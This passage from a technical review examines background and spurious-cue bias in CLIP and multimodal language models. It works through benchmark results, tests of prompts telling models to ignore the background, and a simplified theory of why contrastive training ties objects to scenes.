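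Some scores fell below chance partly because every original question is one that GPT-4o got wrong, usually with a tempting wrong option. GPT-4o itself scored only 17.3 percent. The random sample consists of different questions, so the higher scores on it than on the generated pictures reflect differences in difficulty as well as the effect of the cue.

Each condition also had only ten pictures, so a model that answered correctly half the time, with or without the cue, would still show a 30-point difference in the required direction 13 percent of the time. Because any one of three models could qualify a question, up to about a third of questions whose cue had no effect could pass. Human reviewers had already judged the cues plausible, so the actual share of questions included by mistake is probably much lower.

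Background is also only part of what SpuriVerse tests. Its two largest categories are visual predominance, where the model answers about the most prominent thing in the picture (37.1 percent of questions), and objects that commonly appear together (33.1 percent). The remaining 30 percent is split among four categories, including "contextual cues", the one closest to background bias.

The selection figures may be more useful than the scores. The 194 errors that reviewers attributed to a misleading cue are 1.7 percent of GPT-4o's errors and 0.35 percent of all questions. This is probably an undercount, because GPT-4o made the first selection from its own mistakes. Still, it suggests that most of GPT-4o's errors on typical benchmark questions had other causes.

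### Animals in unusual places

The main photographic test of contrastive models is CounterAnimal, which Wang, Lin and colleagues presented in *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024). They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal class from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They removed poor or ambiguous pictures by hand and labelled the background of each remaining one. They then used a small CLIP trained on the public LAION-400M collection as a reference model, which classified each photograph by choosing from 1,000 class names.

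If the reference model's accuracy for a class varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, the class stayed in. The background with the highest accuracy became the "common" group and the one with the lowest became the "counter" group. The final set has 45 classes, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs. These are some of the reference model's results:

| Animal | Common background | Accuracy | Counter background | Accuracy |
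|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

A class has on average about 160 common and 130 counter photographs, so a difference of 5 points is about one standard error. Some classes may therefore have qualified by chance, but chance cannot explain differences of 24 to 46 points. Other models also did worse on the counter photographs. Two larger CLIP models trained on the same data as the reference model scored more than 17 points lower on them than on the common photographs, and models trained on other data, including OpenAI's, also scored lower.

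Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on more carefully filtered data and two multimodal language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which chose from 20 class names instead of 1,000. They found that ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models did. This comparison is not quite fair, though, because the classes and backgrounds were chosen because a CLIP model failed on them. ImageNet classifiers may have different weaknesses, so a fair test would also include backgrounds on which they failed.

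The word "common" is also misleading, because the groups depend on the reference model's accuracy, not on how often each background occurs. The animals themselves also differ between the groups. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. A flamingo against the sky is flying. Beetles on hands were probably photographed at a different scale from beetles on the ground.

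### What remains after masking the background

Removing the background from the same photographs gives some idea of how much these differences matter. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph. They selected one outline, replaced everything outside it with grey, cropped the picture around the object and classified the result with OpenAI's CLIP. The gap in accuracy between common and counter photographs fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have disappeared if the scene caused all of it.

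A second version used AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input, and the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. But AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, and the outline marks the region to focus on. The result with the grey background is therefore a better test of the effect of removing the scene.

For both results, the researchers used the correct label to choose the outline, picking the one that made the correct class most probable. This would be impossible in real use, but the main finding does not depend on it. When they instead chose the outline using a group of models' confidence, without the label, the gap with grey backgrounds was 8.8 points.

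Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the counter photographs may simply be 8 to 10 points harder, and that spurious backgrounds might not be the main reason for the gap. More than half of the 15-point gap may therefore come from the animals and how people photographed them. The split is approximate, because an imperfect outline can leave in some of the scene and make the scene's contribution look too small. Cropping could make it look too large, because cropping also enlarges distant animals, and some of the improvement may come from their size rather than from the missing background. Either way, the raw CounterAnimal gap overstates background bias.

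### Removing the scene can help or hurt

*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) found that removing the scene around an object helps some models name it but not others, which suggests that scenes do not only mislead models. The study used 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bathrooms and coasts. Each model saw both the full photograph and the object alone on grey, and chose the object's name from eight options.

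| Model | Full scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5 (14 billion parameters) | 91% | 76% |

LLaVA improved by 9 points without the scene and InternVL lost 15. With this many objects, neither difference is likely to be chance.

Of the eight options, one was the correct object and the other seven were objects typical of the other seven kinds of scene. A model that recognises a kitchen can therefore rule out most of the wrong answers without identifying the object. Both models named the scene correctly in more than 96 percent of the full photographs, so some of InternVL's 91 percent may come from this shortcut. LLaVA could have used the same shortcut but still did worse. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the background distracts it.

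The experiment used objects in their original scenes, which are mostly fair evidence of what the objects are. InternVL's accuracy dropped when the objects were isolated on grey, which shows that it benefits from that evidence or that it has difficulty classifying objects on grey. The experiment did not test how often an unusual scene would mislead InternVL.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. They altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked five multimodal language models to count the stripes or legs. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 percent and reduced the share of answers that matched the familiar number from 75.70 to 35.12 percent. The familiar answers fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so other wrong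 answers replaced many of them.

The 21-point gain is weaker evidence about the effect of scenes than it seems. Only two of the seven tasks used realistic pictures, and those came from image generators. The rest, including flags, chessboards and optical illusions, were drawn with code. In several tasks, the "background" is what makes the subject recognisable, such as the shoe around a logo or the rest of a chessboard. Vo and colleagues show that recognising a familiar subject can override what is visible in the picture, and they report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4. This resembles background bias, but the experiment does not imply that a lake behind a sparrow would have a 21-point effect on how a model labels the bird.

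### Varying how badly object and scene match

CounterAnimal and Waterbirds sort pictures into two groups, matched and mismatched. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead measured the mismatch on a scale. They used composites, pasting real objects from ImageNet into photographs from which they had removed the original object.

Their scale uses the weights of trained classifiers. A classifier's last layer has one list of weights for each class, uᵢ for class i, and classes that look alike to the classifier tend to have similar lists. In terms of cosine similarity, the distance between two classes is

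D(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

For each composite, the researchers measured the distance between the pasted object's class and the class of the object originally in the scene. The distance is short when one bird replaces another and long when a television replaces a bird. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the object's size and position and for how hard each cut-out and background was. Nature scenes accounted for most of the interference. In some scenes, more often human environments, accuracy was higher for more distant objects.

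CLIP ViT-B/16 is the only contrastive model among the 35 tested, and none is a multimodal language model, so GPT-4o or Qwen may not show the same curve. The scale is also specific to what image classifiers treat as similar. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance with CLIP's text embeddings or with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, the steady decline did not appear. A label like "unusual scene" may therefore predict errors poorly if it reflects only word meanings.

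### Blond men in CelebA

Some groups that were difficult for older classifiers are easy for a multimodal language model. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains few blond men. Classifiers trained on it in the ordinary way tend to use gender to predict hair colour, and often get fewer than half of the blond men right. Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether the person in each photograph had blond hair. It was right for 96.6 percent of blond men and 98.3 percent of blond women.

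Qwen2-VL was right for 81.7 percent of non-blond men and 74.8 percent of non-blond women, and it called the rest blond. Non-blond women were its worst group. Part of its success with blond men may therefore come from a tendency to answer "yes". Some of its apparent errors may come from the labels, since Hosseini and colleagues found many photographs in which people could not determine the hair colour.

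Gender still has some effect. The odds of "yes" are 2.0 times as high for blond women as for blond men, and 1.5 times as high for non-blond women as for non-blond men. Both factors are smaller than the background factors in the Qwen model's Waterbirds results. Gender is not a background, so this does not show that Qwen2-VL resists misleading scenes. However, blond men are a clear example of a group that is rare in a benchmark's training set but still easy for a zero-shot model to classify.

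## What happens when the model is told to ignore the background

Telling a model to ignore the background would be the easiest remedy for background bias, but published studies disagree about whether it works. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, report that such instructions make no real difference, and Hosseini and colleagues reached much the same conclusion for multimodal language models. But Roder and Schweighofer call the instruction crucial to their results with Qwen3-VL, and Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used similar instructions to reduce background errors by up to 10 percentage points. These studies tested different models on different tasks, and most also changed things other than the instruction.

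### Instructions for CLIP and for text models

Setlur and colleagues tried several prompts on two image tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text tasks, CivilComments and MNLI. They used CLIP for the image tasks and language models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families for the text tasks. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is a mention of religion, race or gender. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never". Each pair below gives the worst-group accuracy, then the average accuracy, in percent.

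| What the prompt asks for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 59.4 / 92.0 | 77.7 / 81.1 | 59.3 / 85.8 | 76.5 / 84.8 |
| Label, ignoring the attribute | 61.4 / 92.6 | 86.7 / 90.3 | 52.8 / 87.4 | 78.0 / 80.6 |
| Label and attribute together | 57.4 / 88.2 | 78.5 / 83.1 | 54.3 / 86.6 | 75.7 / 82.9 |
| Attribute alone | 90.6 / 96.3 | 95.0 / 99.2 | 86.7 / 92.7 | 92.4 / 96.2 |

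The models can clearly detect the spurious attribute. Even in the worst group, they named it correctly at least 86.7 percent of the time. When an instruction to ignore the background fails, then, it is not because the model can't tell water from land. (The same paper has a theorem that derives this combination, poor at the label and good at the attribute, from contrastive training.)

The instruction raised worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points on Waterbirds and 9.0 on CelebA, but lowered it by 6.4 on CivilComments. Setlur and colleagues say that it did not substantively affect worst-group accuracy, which is a fair description of Waterbirds but not of the other two. The average change over the four tasks is only 1.5 points because the gains and losses partly cancel.

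On CelebA, the new wording seems to have suited the task better in general. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points, but average accuracy rose by 9.2, so the worst group stayed about 3.5 points behind. The gain therefore does not show that CLIP obeyed the instruction. It is also unclear which attribute CLIP was supposed to ignore. The paper describes the label as gender and the spurious attribute as hair colour, but the numbers fit the usual arrangement better, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. CLIP identified the spurious attribute correctly in 99 percent of images, and CelebA's hair-colour labels are probably too noisy for that.

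According to the paper's appendix, the ordinary CivilComments prompt already asks the model to classify comments while "ignoring references to religion, race, and gender". The "ignore" version keeps that phrase and adds a sentence telling the model that it is not biased by such references. So unless the appendix contains a mistake, the drop on CivilComments isn't the effect of introducing an instruction to ignore these references either, since both prompts include one.

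For Waterbirds, the appendix doesn't give the wording of the instruction. The plain prompt's 59.38 percent corresponds to 1,339 correct answers out of 2,255, and no whole number out of 642 gives the same figure. The worst group was therefore a landbird group, presumably landbirds on water. If the same group was still the worst with the instruction, CLIP classified 45 more of its 2,255 images correctly and still got about 870 wrong.

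### Why a contrastive model cannot follow an instruction

A contrastive model has no component that could carry out an instruction. CLIP computes the image embedding v from the picture alone, so no wording can make its image encoder concentrate on the bird. A change in wording affects only the text embeddings t in the difference that decides between the two classes:

v · [t(waterbird) − t(landbird)]

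Suppose that the user adds "ignore the background" to both descriptions, and that the phrase adds the same vector d to both text embeddings. The difference becomes

v · [(t(waterbird) + d) − (t(landbird) + d)] = v · [t(waterbird) − t(landbird)]

A phrase such as "ignore the background", added to every class prompt, roughly cancels out when CLIP compares the classes. The cancellation is not exact, because CLIP rescales each embedding to length one and its text encoder can combine the same phrase differently with different class names. The phrase can therefore still change predictions, but not because CLIP treats it as an instruction.

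Naming the background can even make things worse. Imagine that the user writes "a waterbird, ignore the water" and "a landbird, ignore the land". If these phrases add the vectors d(water) and d(land), the difference gains an extra term:

v · [t(waterbird) − t(landbird)] + v · [d(water) − d(land)]

For a picture of a lake, the extra term favours "waterbird", which is the bias the user wanted to remove. The text encoder could avoid this only if it represented "ignore the water" as something other than a mention of water. Web captions usually describe what a picture shows, so training on them would do little to teach the encoder this distinction.

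The same simplification explains why naming both the bird and the scene didn't help. Setlur and colleagues gave CLIP four descriptions, including "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest." If each score is a bird term plus a scene term, the highest-scoring description combines the best-scoring bird with the best-scoring scene, so the choice of bird is the same as before. The bias remains because the embedding of "waterbird" itself leans toward water. Setlur and colleagues say worst-group accuracy changed by less than 1 percent, but it fell by 2.0 points on Waterbirds and 5.0 points on CivilComments. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, if an answer counted as correct only when both the label and the attribute were right.

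Another approach is to choose better descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) uses a guided search over prompts, without fine-tuning, and reports higher zero-shot accuracy and less spurious bias on four benchmarks and five models. This changes which text embeddings CLIP compares with the image. The approach has limits when several cues mislead at once because, as Sarridis and colleagues point out, the classifier has to resist all of them. A description that counters an urban background could leave CLIP just as dependent on a traffic light next to the car.

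### Warnings about misleading scenes

A multimodal language model does process the instruction together with the image tokens, so it could in principle follow it. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-v1.6 with five prompting strategies. Here they are with a fire hydrant as the object; every question also asks for a final "Yes" or "No":

- Ensemble: the model answers "Do you see a fire hydrant in the image?", "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" and "Determine whether there is a fire hydrant in the image", and the majority answer counts.
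- Dual: the model first gets the request "Describe the most prominent objects in this image", and then the plain question.
- Guiding: after "Do you see a fire hydrant in the image?", the prompt continues with "Describe all objects in the image" and asks the model to "pay attention to key details that confirm their presence". It then warns, "Be mindful of misleading background features, but do not ignore real objects."
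- Spurious list: the guiding prompt, plus a list of possible cues that "may appear but are not directly related to" the hydrant, and a request to focus on distinguishing the hydrant "from such irrelevant features".
- Spurious top: the plain question, plus a warning that "the presence or absence of" the strongest cue, such as a road, "does not necessarily indicate the presence or absence of" a hydrant.

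The false-alarm tests used Spurious ImageNet and random photographs, and the recognition tests used HardImageNet. Each pair gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the cue, then without it.

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL: false alarms | Llama: false alarms | LLaVA: false alarms | Qwen2-VL: recognition | Llama: recognition | LLaVA: recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.5 / 1.2 | 11.0 / 2.2 | 12.5 / 2.1 | 98.1 / 91.9 | 95.1 / 84.7 | 91.4 / 85.2 |
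| Ensemble | 8.6 / 1.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 11.0 / 1.9 | 98.5 / 92.4 | 96.8 / 87.0 | 92.4 / 86.4 |
| Dual | 4.0 / 0.4 | 7.6 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 0.8 | 95.2 / 82.3 | 95.2 / 84.4 | 89.3 / 72.0 |
| Guiding | 16.4 / 0.8 | 15.1 / 4.1 | 24.6 / 5.8 | 97.5 / 89.3 | 95.6 / 87.0 | 99.2 / 91.2 |
| Spurious list | 5.5 / 0.5 | 4.8 / 1.0 | 11.1 / 1.6 | 96.5 / 85.9 | 73.3 / 63.2 | 94.8 / 81.2 |
| Spurious top | 4.8 / 0.8 | 10.3 / 2.0 | 9.5 / 1.4 | 97.0 / 88.9 | 95.2 / 85.6 | 89.6 / 82.7 |

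The general warning about misleading backgrounds raised the false alarm rate in scenes with the cue from 9.5 to 16.4 percent for Qwen2-VL, from 11.0 to 15.1 percent for Llama and from 12.5 to 24.6 percent for LLaVA. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that asking the model to focus on key details may reinforce its reliance on the cues.

But the guiding prompt also asks for a description of every object, and this could have caused the increase. The words "fire hydrant" are already in the prompt when the model starts describing a street. If it lists a hydrant by mistake, the rest of its answer depends on that text, and "Yes" becomes the consistent reply. The dual prompt asks for the description before naming the object, and it lowered false alarms for all three models. This fits the explanation, though the two prompts differ in other ways.

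#### Less scene influence, or fewer "yes" answers?

A prompt can reduce false alarms just by making the model answer "no" more often, so it helps to look at the odds. With the plain question, the cue multiplies Qwen2-VL's odds of a false alarm by 8.6. With the dual prompt, it multiplies them by 10.4, even though the false-alarm rate in scenes with the cue is less than half as high. Qwen2-VL also missed more objects with the dual prompt, and its recognition without the cue fell from 91.9 to 82.3 percent. The dual prompt therefore seems to have made Qwen2-VL answer "yes" less often without making it less sensitive to the scene. LLaVA shows the same pattern. For Llama, however, the factor fell from 5.5 to 2.6 with almost no loss of recognition, so the dual prompt does seem to have made it less sensitive to the scene.

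The guiding prompt also affected the models differently. LLaVA answered "yes" more often in all four conditions, and its factor fell slightly, from 6.7 to 5.3. Its extra false alarms are mostly answer bias. For Qwen2-VL the factor rose from 8.6 to 24, because false alarms went up with the cue and down without it. Here the warning, or the description that came with it, really did increase the effect of the scene. (These odds come from rates averaged over many classes, so they are approximate.)

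Answer bias also shows up on completely black images, where there is no scene to mislead the model. With the plain question, Qwen2-VL reported an object in 3.3 percent of them and Llama in 7.0 percent. The ensemble and the dual prompt each reduced both rates to zero.

#### Naming the cue

The spurious-list prompt adds specific cues to the guiding prompt, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. Adding the cues cut false alarms in scenes with the cue by more than half for every model. But Llama's recognition also fell sharply, from 95.6 to 73.3 percent with the cue and from 87.0 to 63.2 percent without it.

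The spurious-top prompt adds only a warning to the plain question, so it is the best test of an instruction alone. It halved Qwen2-VL's false alarms in scenes with the cue, from 9.5 to 4.8 percent. With 7,500 such photographs, chance can't explain a change of that size. The factor also fell, from 8.6 to about 6, so the cue lost some of its influence. False alarms fell less for LLaVA, from 12.5 to 9.5 percent, and less still for Llama, from 11.0 to 10.3 percent, and the factor didn't fall for either model.

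A one-sentence warning prevented about half of Qwen2-VL's false alarms and lowered its recognition by 1 to 3 points. Hosseini and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this model when they conclude that no strategy is significantly better than the plain question. Their conclusion that prompting cannot resolve the problem is supported, because every model still gives more false alarms with the cue than without it under every prompt. This is true even when the prompt names the strongest cue, which someone would have to identify first.

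### An instruction to a model that reasons

Roder and Schweighofer ran a zero-shot test in which they told Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a multimodal language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to ignore the background. The test was a comparison for their main subject, a method that trains classifiers on swapped backgrounds. The Waterbirds prompt reads "Does this picture show a landbird or a waterbird species?", followed by "Ignore the background for your answer" and a request for one word from the two options. They write that the prompt also tells the model to reason about the object, but the printed version contains no such request. Presumably this version of the model reasons by default.

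When told to ignore the background, Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 86.5 percent over the whole Waterbirds test set and 70.6 percent in its worst group. Roder and Schweighofer describe the prompting strategy as crucial and say that performance drops significantly without it. They don't report the accuracy without the instruction, so the size of the drop can't be determined from the paper.

The Waterbirds results from SpurLens offer a rough comparison. The Qwen model in that test scored 64.0 percent in its worst group and, by my calculation from its four accuracies, 81.8 percent over the test images. It was given a definition of "waterbird", unlike Qwen3-VL-Thinking, but was not told to ignore the background. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a newer model that had reasoning and the instruction, scored only 5 to 7 points higher on either measure. The instruction may well have been crucial for Qwen3-VL-Thinking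 with this prompt, but a clear definition of the classes might have achieved much of the same improvement.

The paper does not give accuracies for the four groups, so it is also unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the background. An accuracy of 86.5 percent means about 782 errors in 5,794 images. If the worst group was landbirds on water, it contains about 663 of those errors, and the other three groups have a combined error rate of only 3.4 percent. Background bias would then be the main remaining problem. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, it contains only about 189 errors, and the other three have a combined error rate of 11.5 percent. Many of the errors would then have another cause, perhaps difficulty in deciding which species count as waterbirds.

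Roder and Schweighofer used almost the same instruction on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in front of six backgrounds, such as snow, jungle and beach. The benchmark's six tasks combine breeds and backgrounds in different ways. CLIP received only the names of the breeds.

| Spawrious task | CLIP: worst group | Qwen3-VL-Thinking: worst group | CLIP: overall | Qwen3-VL-Thinking: overall |
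|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 79.6% | 72.8% | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 90.3% | 85.7% | 95.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 79.6% | 73.4% | 91.9% | 86.8% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 92.4% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 87.2% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 79.9% | 73.8% | 92.8% | 88.9% |

CLIP did better on all six Spawrious tasks without any instruction, whereas its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5 percent. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to pretraining data containing many dogs and to these breeds having no strong link to particular backgrounds. If that is right, there was little background bias for an instruction to remove. Qwen3-VL-Thinking still misclassified between 14 and 27 percent of the worst group, but some of these errors are probably just confusion between breeds. Spawrious therefore provides no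 real evidence on whether the instruction works.

### Prompts for recognising actions

Zhou and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of wordings. They asked models to recognise what a person is doing in videos from HAT Action Swap, which place a person performing one action in the scene of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. With these videos, they could measure separately how often the model chose the person's real action and how often it chose the action that belongs to the background.

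The bias is strong even without any instruction. When CLIP chose among all 400 action names using a single frame, it named the real action in 4.3 percent of the videos and the background's action in 15.1 percent. The bias was strongest for distinctive scenes. In videos with the background of a weather forecast, CLIP chose "presenting weather forecast" 89 percent of the time, but the background never led it to choose "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many places. With five options, CLIP chose the real action in 29.3 percent of cases and the background's action in 53.7 percent. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, a multimodal language model, did somewhat better, choosing the real action in 40.3 percent of cases and the background's action in 48.8 percent.

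Zhou and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-4o mini, using a smaller set of 2,366 videos covering 50 actions. They wrote several prompts by hand, then had GPT-4.1 write 20 more, one at a time. After each attempt, they gave GPT-4.1 the results on a quarter of the videos. They used the other three quarters, about 1,775 videos, for the evaluation.

| Prompt for GPT-4o mini | Real action | Background's action |
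|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Neutral question, options start with "a video of a human" | 33.9% | 46.7% |
| Handwritten: focus on the person, ignore the background | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Handwritten: look at the background, not the person | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Best automated prompt | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| Worst automated prompt | 39.6% | 50.3% |

The handwritten instruction reduced background errors by 4.4 points. The paper reports 4.75 points, but that figure is for the prompt with the changed answer options. Those options also lowered the share of correct answers by 5.2 points, so GPT-4o mini was replacing background errors with other errors. The handwritten instruction raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, which is hardly distinguishable from chance with this many videos.

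The automated prompts reduced background errors by up to 9.9 points. The best one tells the model to ignore where the video takes place and say what the person is doing "based only on their movements". Another prompt tied with it on background errors but was slightly less accurate. Picking the best of 20 prompts by their scores exaggerates the gain a little, but it can't explain the whole gain, because ten of them reduced background errors by at least 7.6 points.

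Ten of the 20 prompts led to 45.3 to 46.7 percent correct answers, and the other ten to 39.2 to 40.7 percent. All ten prompts in the better group use a form of "ignore" or "disregard". Eight of the ten in the worse group use other phrases, such as "without considering the background" or "Do not use any background information." The other two contain "Ignore the surroundings" and "ignoring the background", and the handwritten instruction, which also uses "ignore", did about as badly. So the verb seems to matter, but using it doesn't guarantee the higher accuracy. A six-point difference between near-synonyms, with no intermediate cases, is strange, and I would want to see each prompt run several times before concluding that the wording is responsible.

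Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini chose the background's action in 41.6 percent of the videos, about twice as often as random guessing among five options would. When Zhou and colleagues asked it to look only at the background, it chose the background's action just 1.6 percentage points more often than with the neutral question. These instructions do not give the user precise control over which part of the picture the model relies on.

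### What could explain the disagreement

The type of model explains part of the disagreement between papers. Setlur and colleagues' results on Waterbirds and CelebA come from CLIP, which cannot follow instructions, so they don't show how a model that follows instructions would behave. Their results for language models come from text tasks. But Hosseini and colleagues, Roder and Schweighofer, and Zhou and colleagues all gave their instructions to multimodal language models, so the disagreement among these three papers must have another cause.

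Reasoning before answering may partly explain why instructions helped some models and not others, because Qwen3-VL-Thinking reasons and the models in SpurLens do not by default. However, GPT-4o mini is not a reasoning model either, and most of the prompts that helped it simply asked for the action. In SpurLens, the guiding prompt had the models write a description before answering, and they gave more false alarms. Written intermediate steps are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an instruction to help. A model trained to reason at length may still use an instruction better than one that merely lists objects, but none of these papers tested that.

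I think the task explains more. Waterbirds and HAT Action Swap always show the thing to be classified, so a model told to ignore the background still has something to use. In SpurLens, a false alarm occurs on a photograph with no hydrant. If the model ignores the street, nothing relevant is left to look at, and it has to conclude from the rest of the picture that the hydrant is missing. SpurLens also leaves less room for improvement, because the models made false alarms on about 10 percent of these photographs, whereas GPT-4o mini chose the background's action in half of the HAT videos.

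The wording of an instruction matters at least as much as its presence. The best and worst automated prompts for GPT-4o mini both tell it to disregard the background, but they differ by 8.7 points in background errors, more than the 5.9-point average benefit of all 20 prompts over the neutral question. Comparing one instruction with one neutral prompt could therefore show a large benefit or almost none, depending on the wording.

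### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by running one multimodal language model on the same images with and without reasoning, and with and without the instruction. Each of the four conditions would need perhaps ten wordings, so that researchers can compare the instruction's effect with the variation between paraphrases. On Waterbirds this would take about 230,000 short answers, which is feasible with an open model.

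Neutral prompts should be as similar as possible to the instructions they are compared with. Yang and colleagues' standard prompt for SpuriVerse forbids the model to explain its answer, while their "spurious aware" prompt asks it to describe the potentially misleading features and then answer without using them. A difference in results between these two could come from the warning or from letting the model write more than one letter. Their third prompt is a better baseline for the warning because it asks the model to think step by step but doesn't mention misleading features. For prompts that don't ask for reasoning, a sentence such as "Look carefully at the picture" would be a suitable baseline.

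The results should cover all four groups. If the instruction works, the scene effect shrinks for both kinds of bird, and the model distinguishes the birds at least as well as before. If it only changes answer bias, one minority group improves and the other gets worse. The same prompts should also be tested on photographs without the object, where the warnings in SpurLens hurt performance most.

Roder and Schweighofer evidently also ran Qwen3-VL-Thinking without the instruction, since they report that its performance dropped. Comparing the four group accuracies from the runs with and without the instruction would show how much it changed the background's influence, at least for one prompt and one model.

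## Why training on captions ties objects to scenes, and whether scale helps

CLIP names the background of a Waterbirds picture correctly at least 90 percent of the time in every group, but misclassifies about four in ten birds in its worst group. Setlur and colleagues prove that contrastive training can produce this combination in a simplified model of captioned images. Their analysis also gives some idea of whether larger models or more data should help, and we can check this against published results.

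### A simplified model of captioned images

Each image has a label y and a background c, and each of these is +1 or −1. For Waterbirds, +1 would be a waterbird or a water background, and −1 a landbird or a land background. The two labels are equally common, and the background agrees with the label with probability p:

P(c = y) = p, where p > ½

The image encoder receives an object feature and a background feature:

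x_r = y + noise, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ

x_c = c

The background feature has no noise, so it always identifies the background. The object feature is right on average but can mislead on a single image, as when a bird is small or blurred. (The images also contain random numbers unrelated to either, which don't affect the argument.)

The four captions are "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". Each names either the bird or the background, and its image is a random picture that matches it. An image captioned "waterbird" can therefore have any background, and one captioned "water" can show any bird.

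The image encoder φ and the text encoder ω each produce a short list of numbers, and the score of an image x with a caption t is φ(x)·ω(t). Setlur and colleagues replace CLIP's usual loss with the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to solve exactly:

loss = −2 × (average score of matching pairs) + (average squared score of random pairs)

The first term rewards high scores for images with their own captions. The second penalises large scores for images and captions paired at random.

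### Why "waterbird" and "water" get the same representation

If p is 0.95, then 95 percent of waterbird pictures have a water background, and 95 percent of pictures with a water background show a waterbird. The captions "waterbird" and "water" therefore appear with nearly the same images. The table gives the probability that the caption in each column is true of an image when the caption in the row is true:

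| | waterbird | water | land | landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| water | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| land | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| landbird | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

In the proof, the best text features are the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every caption, and its eigenvalue measures how much that feature helps to match captions with images. The matrix has four:

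| waterbird, water, land, landbird | Eigenvalue | Value at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 2p | 1.9 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 2(1 − p) | 0.1 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 | 0 |

The first pattern is the same for every caption, so it can't tell them apart. The second separates the two water captions from the two land captions. Only the third would let the model give different answers for the bird and the background. Its eigenvalue is small because it helps only with the 5 percent of images where the bird and background don't match.

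Setlur and colleagues give the encoders two dimensions, so the text encoder keeps the first two patterns and drops the third. "Waterbird" and "water" both become (1, 1), and "landbird" and "land" both become (1, −1). Asking this model for the bird is then the same as asking for the background. (The matrix leaves out the noise in the object feature. Including it would make the text vectors differ in length, but the two classifiers would still give the same answers.)

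### Why noise shifts weight to the background

The model now has a single score for telling "waterbird or water" from "landbird or land", and training has to decide how much each image feature contributes to it. In the solution, the score is

s(x) = [sin θ / √(σ² + 1)] x_r + [cos θ] x_c

The model answers "waterbird" (or "water") when s is positive. The angle θ is between 0 and 45 degrees and shrinks as the noise grows. Both features have the same average difference between the two sides, but the object feature varies more from image to image, so it separates the images less cleanly and training gives it less weight.

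Consider a waterbird on land, where y = +1 and c = −1. The label is correct only if the object feature outweighs the background:

x_r > √(σ² + 1) × cot θ

Because θ is below 45 degrees, the right-hand side is greater than 1. The object feature of a waterbird is normally distributed around 1, so it passes this threshold less than half the time. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error in the worst group is

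error = Φ( [√(σ² + 1) cot θ − 1] / σ ) > ½

This is worse than guessing. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

With p = 0.95, the eigenvectors of the paper's image matrix give a label accuracy on the mismatched groups of about 16 percent at σ = 1 and about 2 percent at σ = 2. The background classifier is the same function, so on these images it is correct exactly when the label classifier is wrong, about 84 percent of the time at σ = 1 and 98 percent at σ = 2. The theorem's claim that the background classifier is nearly perfect therefore holds only when the object feature is fairly noisy.

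### How well the assumptions fit CLIP

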